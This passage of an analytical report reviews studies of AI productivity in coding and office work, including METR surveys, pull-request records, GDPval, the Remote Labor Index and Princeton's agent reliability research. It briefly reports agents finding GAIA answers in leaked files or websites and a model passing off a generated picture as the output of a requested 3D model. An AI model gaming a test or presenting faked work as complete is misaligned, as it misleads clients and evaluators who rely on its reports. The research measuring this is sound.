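| How much faster is the new day's work? | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3x |

All three answers describe the same engineer using the same tool. Measuring the speedup on the work the engineer did in a day before AI leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks AI does well. Measuring it on the work the engineer now does in a day credits AI with 20 hours of pull requests, most of which nobody would have written by hand. The increase in value is between these two measurements, provided people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI speeds up each kind of work.

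So the survey's median of 3x for speed doesn't contradict its 2x for value, but either figure could be wrong. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may think about AI more than most. METR's own staff, who know the earlier results best, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven people claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

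The March 2025 figure, a gain of 1.3x, is the most worrying. Developers in METR's first trial believed at the time that they had a similar gain, a 20% cut in time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually slower. The survey covered other people doing other work, so 1.3x could still be right for them, but METR's trial is the only measurement from that spring to compare it with.

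If people exaggerate by the same proportion every year, the rise from 1.3x to 2x would reflect a real increase of about 50%. But respondents gave both answers in one sitting, and anyone who feels that AI has improved will naturally remember the past as worse. METR wants to ask the same people the same questions later, which would be a much better test.

Anthropic's staff report the largest gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's best internal model in October 2026 estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.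 METR examined the company for eleven weeks and estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it.

### More pull requests, more review by AI

Records of developers' work measure output without relying on anyone's impressions. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

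That ratio includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI, He and colleagues compared each developer with his or her own earlier output, and with colleagues in the same month whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their preferred model amounts to this:

$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta A_{it} + \gamma \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

In the model, the number of pull requests $y$ by developer $i$ in month $t$ depends on their usual output $\alpha_i$, whatever affected everyone that month $\delta_t$, and two measures of AI use, $A$ and $C$. $A$ is 1 in months when the developer used AI, and $C$ is the total number of lines AI had written for them up to the month before. At the level of use in April 2026, the estimated gain from AI is 1.46 times. About 12% comes as soon as a developer starts using AI, and the rest builds up with use.

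The size of this gain is uncertain. Productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster, so part of the apparent gain may come from their own productivity rather than from AI. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with colleagues who hadn't yet started using AI, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate a gain that grows with use.

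The company's records can't show whether the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 caused the jump that so many programmers described, even though its developers got both models during the study. When He and colleagues added a fictitious release, dated August 2025, to their statistical model, it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did. Developers were using AI more every month, and the effect of better models can't be separated from the effect of more practice in the data.

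The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's early trial, in which developers working on mature projects got no faster.

The number of pull requests to review rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only by half. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, but the company coped mostly by handing review over to AI tools, which reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The company didn't have to undo changes more often than before, which suggests that obvious breakages didn't become more common but is little evidence about whether the code is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

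Monthly spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it had many new projects and didn't limit developers' spending on AI.

Anthropic reports a far larger increase, with its contributors merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this means for research. If researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time coding, and code output grows by a factor $M$ while everything else they do stays the same, a standard economic model gives a total gain of $M^\beta$. If they spent half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code gives a total gain of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$.

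Kwa's own estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, because some of the new code is probably for things that hardly matter. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, as METR's early trial suggests it might, the gain falls to about 2 times. Others at METR disagree with the analysis, but it shows how an eightfold increase can lead to a much smaller overall gain when coding is only part of the job.

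### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. With all three, however, developers worked on only 50% more projects and produced only 30% more releases (finished versions that others can install).

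Before a release, people still have to review the code, test the product and decide what it should do. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before, $X$, and the human work done on it, $H$:

$$Y = \left[ a X^{\rho} + (1-a) H^{\rho} \right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The number $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low and makes $\rho$ equal to −3. Suppose a single stage weights the two inputs equally and both start at 1. Doubling $X$ alone raises the stage's output by 21%, and making $X$ infinite raises it by only 26%.

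Under this model, coding tools could keep improving at a constant rate while each improvement adds less to the amount of software companies release, until it adds almost nothing. Programmers could correctly see steady improvement while their employers correctly see a plateau. The limit on how much software companies release rises only if AI takes over some of the work that follows coding, or if people reorganise that work. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, a report from MIT's business school, Demirer suggests reorganising it by using smaller teams and moving people to the end of the process.

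So far, releases have not levelled off. Autocomplete raised them by 10%, and agents working alongside the developer by a further 20%, so the later generation added more even at this end of the process. (Agents that work alone can't publish a release, so there is no figure for them.)

Fewer of the benefits seem to reach users. Demirer and colleagues found a general increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps during their first three months. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. These figures also leave out programs that people write for personal use or that companies keep internal. The theatre lighting application for three people was useful to its maker, but would have little effect on app store figures.

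Estimates for programmers as a whole are smaller still. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, used a program that recognises AI-written Python to examine 30 million commits. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%.

### Comparing one year with another

Developers using AI took 56% less time in a 2022 trial, 19% more time in one from early 2025 and up to 18% less in one from later that year. These results don't show a trend in how useful the tools were. The 2022 saving was the largest mainly because the developers were writing a small program from scratch, not because the tool they used, Copilot, was the most useful of the three.

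Better comparisons keep the developers, the task or the method fixed. METR studied returning developers, its pilot used the same task, and Demirer and colleagues applied one method to successive tools. All of these point towards larger gains from newer tools, and because they have different weaknesses, they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. AI therefore probably helped developers more in 2026 than in early 2025, at least with writing code.

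It is unclear how much the speedup has grown, or whether its growth is slowing. Each comparison covers only two or three points in time, which is too few to tell. The survey's medians are weak evidence of a slowdown. They rise by 0.7 and then by 0.5, but respondents gave the first median from memory and the last as a forecast.

Better models are also only one possible cause. Between 2025 and 2026, developers got agents, learned how to use them and changed which jobs they took on, and at least one company handed much of its code review to AI. Only METR's pilot separates the effect of the model from these other changes. METR could track that effect over time if it repeated the same task with each major release, included Opus 4.6 in every round for comparison, and used people new to the task each time.

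## Office work judged by experts and clients

Comparing successive models on office work means paying people to judge it, because no automatic test can show whether a slide deck or a floor plan is good enough to use. Some researchers ask people to compare the model's unaided work with a professional's, while others measure how well professionals work with the model's help.

### A blind choice between two products

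GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the test's 1,320 tasks, basing them on work they had done. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* mentions one task in which an investment banker has to survey the competitors in last-mile delivery. The model gets the request and any files it needs, and has to return a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

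Other experts in the same occupation then compare the model's product with a professional's, without labels, and say which is better or call it a tie. For the first results, each model made three attempts at 220 of the tasks, and three experts graded each attempt. A comparison took over an hour. The experts could sometimes guess where a product came from, as when Grok's output occasionally included its own name. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

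| OpenAI model | Released | Share of comparisons with a professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | early 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The figure for GPT-5.2 comes from Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, and the last two come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Patwardhan and colleagues called the progress of OpenAI's models roughly linear. That was a fair description up to GPT-5, when the figures had been rising by nearly two points a month. They rose 32 points in the following four months, but only two from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

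Part of the 32-point jump may come from a change in how ties are counted. The original paper defines its rates for GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 as the share of comparisons the model won, which may leave out ties. OpenAI includes ties in its rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Tidier formatting may explain another part. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, including black squares in over half of its PDFs. When OpenAI's researchers told it to convert its pages to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five points. Users benefit from clean pages too, but this improvement needed only a longer prompt.

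The small gain at the end doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the highest achievable score may be some way below 100%. When other experts re-rated the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in about 23% of ratings. If experts disagree that much, even a clearly better product will sometimes lose. OpenAI also seems to have stopped using GDPval. Its launch tables for *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, omit it and report other tests of professional work. On one of these, AutomationBench, the score rose from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% for Astra.

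OpenAI designed GDPval and reports many of the scores, including those of its competitors, so some suspicion is reasonable. The test didn't obviously favour OpenAI at the start, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. But OpenAI has published the 220 tasks, so any company can now train its models for this kind of work. In April 2026 OpenAI reported scores of 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

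An independent MIT study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. It concludes that models have mostly improved continuously and across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden leaps on a few.

### What a win saves the person

A win rate isn't a measure of usefulness, because someone still has to check the product and replace it if it is bad. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the effect with a simple formula. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

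$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H,$$

where $M$ is the time the model takes, $R$ the time to review its work, $H$ the time the task takes by hand and $w$ the model's win rate. On the 220 tasks, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes.

| Model | Win rate | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 min | 0.87x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 min | 1.12x |
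| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 231 min | 1.7x |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 175 min | 2.3x |
| A perfect model | 100% | 114 min | 3.6x |

The first two speed-ups are in the paper. The others come from applying the same formula to later scores, assuming that newer models take as long as GPT-5 and that their work needs as much checking.

With these numbers, a model saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o beat a professional one time in eight, so it would have made the average task slower. Above the threshold, each extra percentage point saves another four minutes, so the user's gain follows the win rate quite closely. But even a perfect model can't make the expert more than 3.6 times as fast unless the expert spends less time checking, so the gain would level off however much the models improved.

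These savings are calculated, not measured. The formula can understate them because a product that loses is often still usable. Experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing products as bad or catastrophic, and most often called them acceptable but weaker. The formula can also overstate the savings because it leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. About 3% of the losing products were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis, and one of those could easily cost more than the model had saved on all the other tasks.

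### Whole projects for a client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can complete freelance projects from start to finish. The researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They collected 240 projects, mostly from people who work through the freelance platform Upwork, along with the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished product for each. Half of the projects had taken at least 11.5 hours, and all 240 together were worth about $144,000.

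Three evaluators compare the agent's product with the freelancer's and decide whether it meets the brief as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Evaluators agreed 94% of the time at launch, but high agreement is expected when they reject nearly everything.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects, and would have earned $1,720. Across all agents, the most common fault was poor quality, which affected 45.6% of the products that the researchers analysed. Another 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files and 14.8% were inconsistent, though some products had more than one of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different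 from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

By early July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had acceptably completed 15.8% of the freelance jobs it was tested on, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put the figure at 16.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 was second with 8.3%. Most of Fable 5's work was still unacceptable. For example, its redesign of an engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs around the stone were crude and rounded.

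### Why the same model scores 85% and 6%

| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

One of the freelance projects is to redesign a bathroom. The client supplies a scanned plan of the property, photographs and measurements, and wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture layout options and photorealistic pictures of the new room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model that should have produced the picture was misshapen and had no surface textures, so a client couldn't have used it to get a new picture after moving a wall or changing the tiles.

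A GDPval task based on the same job might ask only for the floor plan, and tell the language model where to find each measurement and how to lay out the page. If the language model drew a slightly better plan than the professional, it would win. In the freelance project, the same plan would get no credit if the 3D model was unusable.

Having to complete every part lowers the score, but it can't explain the whole difference. A model with an independent 85% chance of getting each part right would complete a three-part project 61% of the time. The project would need about 17 such parts for the model's chance of completing it to fall to 6%.

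The kind of work probably explains much of the rest. Freelance projects include a lot of 3D design, video, architecture and audio, while GDPval has more of the documents and spreadsheets that models handle well. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. On GDPval, by contrast, models won less often on longer tasks.

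Performance also depends on how detailed the instructions are. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts by more than half, leaving out advice such as how to approach the problem or where in the files to look, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. The freelance briefs contain enough information for the project, but a client who hires a professional has less reason to explain how to do it.

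The bathroom also shows why a demonstration can easily make a model look better than it is. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The judge ranked the models in about the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. To spot the faked picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which today's agents still do badly. A busy client who glanced at the picture might make the same mistake and discover the problem only when the builder needed the 3D file.

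Even the freelance projects are tidier than most jobs, because they exclude work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions.

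### Slowing down on one test and speeding up on the other

On GDPval, the last three gains in the table for OpenAI's models are 32, 12 and 2 points. On the Remote Labor Index, the record rose from 2.5% to 2.9%, 4.2%, 8.3% and 15.8%, with each gain larger than the last. In the first half of 2026, someone could reasonably have concluded from GDPval alone that progress in office work was levelling off, or from the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects alone that it was accelerating.

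These trends are compatible, because percentages usually move slowly near 0% and 100%. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the score rose by 14 points on GDPval and 4 points on the freelance projects, but the odds of success grew by similar factors, 2.3 and 2.6. The match is partly luck, since GPT-5.2 completed only six freelance projects and GPT-5.5 completed fifteen. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the odds rose much more on GDPval than on the freelance projects.

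When agents fail almost every project, comparing them with each other can show progress that their pass rates don't. Mazeika and colleagues also asked evaluators which of two agents had come closer to completing a project. Newer models generally did better, even though nearly all the products were unacceptable. A freelancer who needed something to hand to a client would have noticed no difference between those models, because a video that is closer to acceptable still has to be remade.

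The improvement on freelance projects since October came from better harnesses as well as better models. For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave the models a stronger harness, with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise each product and send it back for revision. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same harness, but Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 only $50. The Center raised the limit because Fable 5 costs more per token. Fable 5 completed about 38 projects and Opus 4.8 about 20. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but we don't know how well Opus 4.8 would have done with $150.

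### Giving different models to different professionals

Unlike those two tests, two experiments by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, measure what happens when a person works with a model. In the first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, each using one of 13 models or no AI. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators.

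In a second experiment, closer to ordinary office work, Merali (2025, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and again assigned them at random to one of 13 models or none. In one task, a manager had to rewrite a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should open a factory in Greece, checking every figure against two long International Monetary Fund reports. Tasks took about 26 minutes. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional rated it at least 5 out of 7.

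Like METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, this experiment separates the effect of the model from the effect of people's growing skill. Participants in the same study worked on the same set of tasks and were randomly assigned an old or a new model. On average, the groups differ only in the model, so any systematic difference in their results should come from the model.

Merali's main estimate comes from a regression of this form:

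$$\log T = a_{\text{task}} + b \cdot m$$

Here $T$ is the time a person took, $a_{\text{task}}$ allows for the profession and task, and $m$ is the number of months between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and the release of the model they used. The estimate of $b$ is −0.0069, which means that each year of model progress cut the time by about 8%. If progress continued at that rate, a 25-minute task would become two minutes shorter in the first year but only 1.4 minutes shorter in the fifth. The constant percentage is an assumption, which the experiment doesn't test against other patterns of change.

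The 8% is also weaker evidence about newer models than it seems, because the regression includes people who had no AI and sets their $m$ to zero. Even if every model had saved the same amount of time, the fitted line would slope downwards, because the people without AI are at the left end and take longer. When Merali looked only at people who had AI, tenfold more training compute cut their time by about 6%, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate, so newer, larger models may have saved no extra time. Merali's forecast that language models could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years depends on the 8% being right and continuing.

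Another headline result, an 81% increase in earnings per minute with AI, needs similar care. Adjusted for the task, the average time fell by only about 2.4 minutes, which could be due to chance. Average earnings per minute depend heavily on a few very fast workers. If two people each take 30 minutes over a $15 task, they average $0.50 a minute. If one takes five minutes and the other 55, the average is $1.64, although their total time is the same. AI may have let some people finish very quickly while helping most much less.

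### Analytical and agentic tasks

Merali divided the tasks into analytical ones, such as interpreting a statistical test, and agentic ones that needed several steps with other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Each year of model progress cut the time spent on analytical tasks by 10.7% and on agentic tasks by 4.8%, though the true figure for agentic tasks could be zero. Access to any model raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and $0.34 on agentic ones.

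The difference in earnings is probably real, but the difference in yearly progress is doubtful because it nearly disappears (10.5% versus 9.6%) after adjustment for participants' backgrounds and abilities. Participants had only a chat window. The model couldn't open the spreadsheet or send the email, so the person had to carry out every step. The experiment shows that a chatbot helps less when much of the work happens in other programs, but it did not test how much an agent with access to those programs would help.

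### Better answers that didn't become better work

Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks by themselves, and their average quality grade rose by about half a point, out of 7, for every tenfold increase in training compute. The best scored above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, regardless of how much compute was used to train their model. They improved on the answers of weak models, but when they used the strongest models, they handed in much worse work than those models had produced alone.

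Merali suggests that people can improve an answer only if it isn't much better than what they could write themselves. They may also have stopped once the work seemed good enough, even though an answer graded above 6 would have doubled their pay. Perhaps many of them couldn't tell how good the answer was, or gave the model poorer instructions than the researchers did. The translators' grades did rise with larger models, so the problem isn't universal.

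If other professionals behave the same way, a consultant who switches to a much stronger model but keeps rewriting its answers could correctly report that the finished work is no better. A colleague who has learned when to leave the answers alone would report a large improvement from the same model.

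## Reliability and the errors that persist

Two models can each get 85 out of 100 office tasks right and still differ a lot in how useful they are. If one always fails on the same 15 tasks, its user can learn to do those by hand. If the other fails on a different 15 each time, its user has to check all 100. The average success rate doesn't measure this difference, so it can rise for years while users still don't know when to trust a particular answer.

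### Four parts of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure aspects of reliability that the average leaves out. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The researchers ran the models as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions with short, exact answers, which may require searching the web, reading attached files and writing some code. On τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each agent on each task five times under the same conditions, and also tested it with reworded instructions, tools that sometimes failed and data in unfamiliar formats.

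The study groups twelve metrics into four dimensions, which Rabanser and colleagues illustrate with imagined cases:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. An airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two is inconsistent.
- Robustness is whether the agent copes with changes that shouldn't matter. An agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM" is not robust.
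- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence shows how likely it is to be right. If a code reviewer claims 90% confidence but is right only 55% of the time, a company can't safely let it block changes automatically.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results. Of two agents that each complete 80% of their filing tasks, one might put a few files in the wrong folder while the other permanently deletes documents.

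The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved only a little. On GAIA, accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by about 0.03, according to causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a company blog post about the study's first version.

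The exact ratio of seven to one is out of date. The first version covered only 14 models, and Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected an error in one of the metrics. They also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers, for example from a file or website that contained them, and they blocked that access. After these changes, they still find that reliability has barely improved on GAIA and has improved moderately on τ-bench.

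The newest models fit the same pattern. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results page, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 were all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Some parts of reliability have improved. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they haven't become better at discrimination, which is reporting more confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, from a low level. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline,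 clean)* gives a discrimination score of 0.567 for a model released in December 2025. If you picked one of its successes and one failure at random, the model would have reported more confidence in the success only about 57% of the time.

Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but they still charged or refunded the wrong amounts. GPT-4o, an older language model, judged these violations, so the counts also contain errors.

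Agents coped well with faulty tools but varied a lot in how they handled reworded instructions. On GAIA, several did much worse when the instructions contained the kinds of typos and abbreviations that people use. The test of faulty tools was mild, though. It disrupted 20% of tool calls, but according to the paper's outline of the code, the test software retried each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2\%$ of calls would have ended in an error that the agent had to deal with.

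*Claw-Eval* (2026), a harsher test, found a larger effect when it caused up to 60% of tool calls to fail or stall. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resilient of the three models in the main comparison. At the highest fault rate, it completed 77% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 56.5% on all three. That gap was 20.5 points, compared with 9.9 when the tools worked normally.

### Why an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent

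The metric that the researchers corrected is outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. For a single task, the score depends on the success rate like this:

| Success rate | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
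|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |

An agent that used to fail at a job every time and now succeeds nine times in ten has gone from useless to very useful, but its consistency has fallen from 1 to 0.64. The original, mistaken formula would have put its consistency at 0, as it did for any task with mixed results.

This pattern shows up in the GAIA results. In the table on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent gets 12.9% of answers right and has an outcome consistency of 0.84. Three agents with accuracies of 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2% have exactly the same consistency. The lowest consistency, 0.58, belongs to two agents that get about a third of the answers right. Sorting the 15 agents by accuracy and averaging them in groups of five gives the following:

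| Agents on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five least accurate | 25.5% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Middle five | 44.3% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Five most accurate | 72.0% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The formula can explain the dip in consistency in the middle group, but it does little to explain why overall reliability rises so slowly. Outcome consistency makes up a ninth of the overall score. Without it, the most accurate agents would still score only about 0.08 higher than the least accurate ones. Replacing it with accuracy would widen that gap to only about 0.13.

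Limited room to improve explains more of the gap. The least accurate agents already scored 0.91 on robustness, so that part of the reliability score couldn't rise much. Allowing for this, the best group's accuracy is about 62% of the way from the weakest group's score to a perfect score, and its reliability is about 31% of the way. By this comparison reliability lags by a factor of two, whereas the raw difference in points suggests a factor of six. Each group mixes older models with newer, smaller ones, so these figures compare weak agents with strong ones and don't measure progress over time.

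Rabanser and colleagues chose measures that don't depend on accuracy, because an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random. They recognise that an agent can therefore score well by failing consistently. Some agents were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, and the researchers think this is probably because they got those questions wrong every time. They also found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Consistent failure by the small models could also explain part of this.

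They also answer the objection that a capable enough model would automatically be reliable. They accept this for a perfect model, but argue that today's agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. This is a good reply for equally accurate agents, but it is less convincing as a defence of the trend in outcome consistency, because the models' accuracy on GAIA ranges from 13% to 79%. A model that goes from never solving a task to always solving it has to pass through a stage where it solves it only sometimes.

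### Getting it right every time

For someone who wants to leave an agent unattended, a more useful measure is the share of tasks it completes on every attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5 to operate a computer, given ten attempts at each task, completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. It failed all ten attempts at the remaining 22%, which the formula above would count as perfectly consistent.

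Either percentage can describe the agent's usefulness, depending on the user. Someone who can easily recognise a good result and is willing to try again will eventually get one on most tasks. A company that runs the same job every night without supervision can rely on the agent for only about a third of tasks. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate is meant to account for users who need more than an even chance of success.

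Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. In *New Paper*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the researchers tentatively suggest that low reliability helps explain why agents have affected the economy only gradually despite doing so well on benchmarks. This is plausible, but the experience of software companies suggests another cause, which is that people still have to review and release what the agents produce.

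A benchmark average can stay the same even when many individual results change. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, from October 2026, reports that when researchers repeated 50 tasks that agents had already attempted, results varied on 18% of tasks for an agent using GPT-Sol and on 46% for one using Sonnet. The agents had different mixes of earlier successes and failures, so part of that difference may not come from the models. Over all tasks, the average score rose by 0.03 at most for any model, because gains on some tasks cancelled out losses on others. Anyone comparing models can mostly ignore this variation. But two people who give the same agent the same job can get different results, so their differing accounts of it can both be accurate.

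Consistency does seem to improve once an agent succeeds at nearly everything. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies the Princeton measures to CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. The agents passed 93% of the time on average, and the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. Yet their average stated confidence was 32.1%. Someone who relied on that figure would check almost everything, and the effort of checking would cancel out much of the benefit.

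### Newer models that did worse

Even when language models improve overall, a new model can do some jobs worse than an old one. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, September 2026) reported that checking engineering requirements is one such job. A requirement states what a system must do, such as how far a robotic arm on a space station has to move an object. Mistakes in requirements can be very expensive if nobody notices them until the system is built.

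Experts marked the faults in two sets of requirements. The researchers then gave the same task to ten models, five generations each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and ran the tests 100 times. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the faults and wrongly flagged 11% of the fault-free items. Models nearly always missed unnecessary or incorrect requirements, because recognising them requires understanding the whole system, not just the wording.

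At least one newer model did worse than an older one. The many repeated runs make an unlucky attempt an unlikely explanation. But performance could still have improved overall across the five generations, and the requirement sets were small, one with only 13 requirements. For an engineer deciding whether to use the latest model for this job, how well it performs matters more than the trend. A tool that misses half of the faults can provide a useful second opinion, but the engineer still has to read every requirement.

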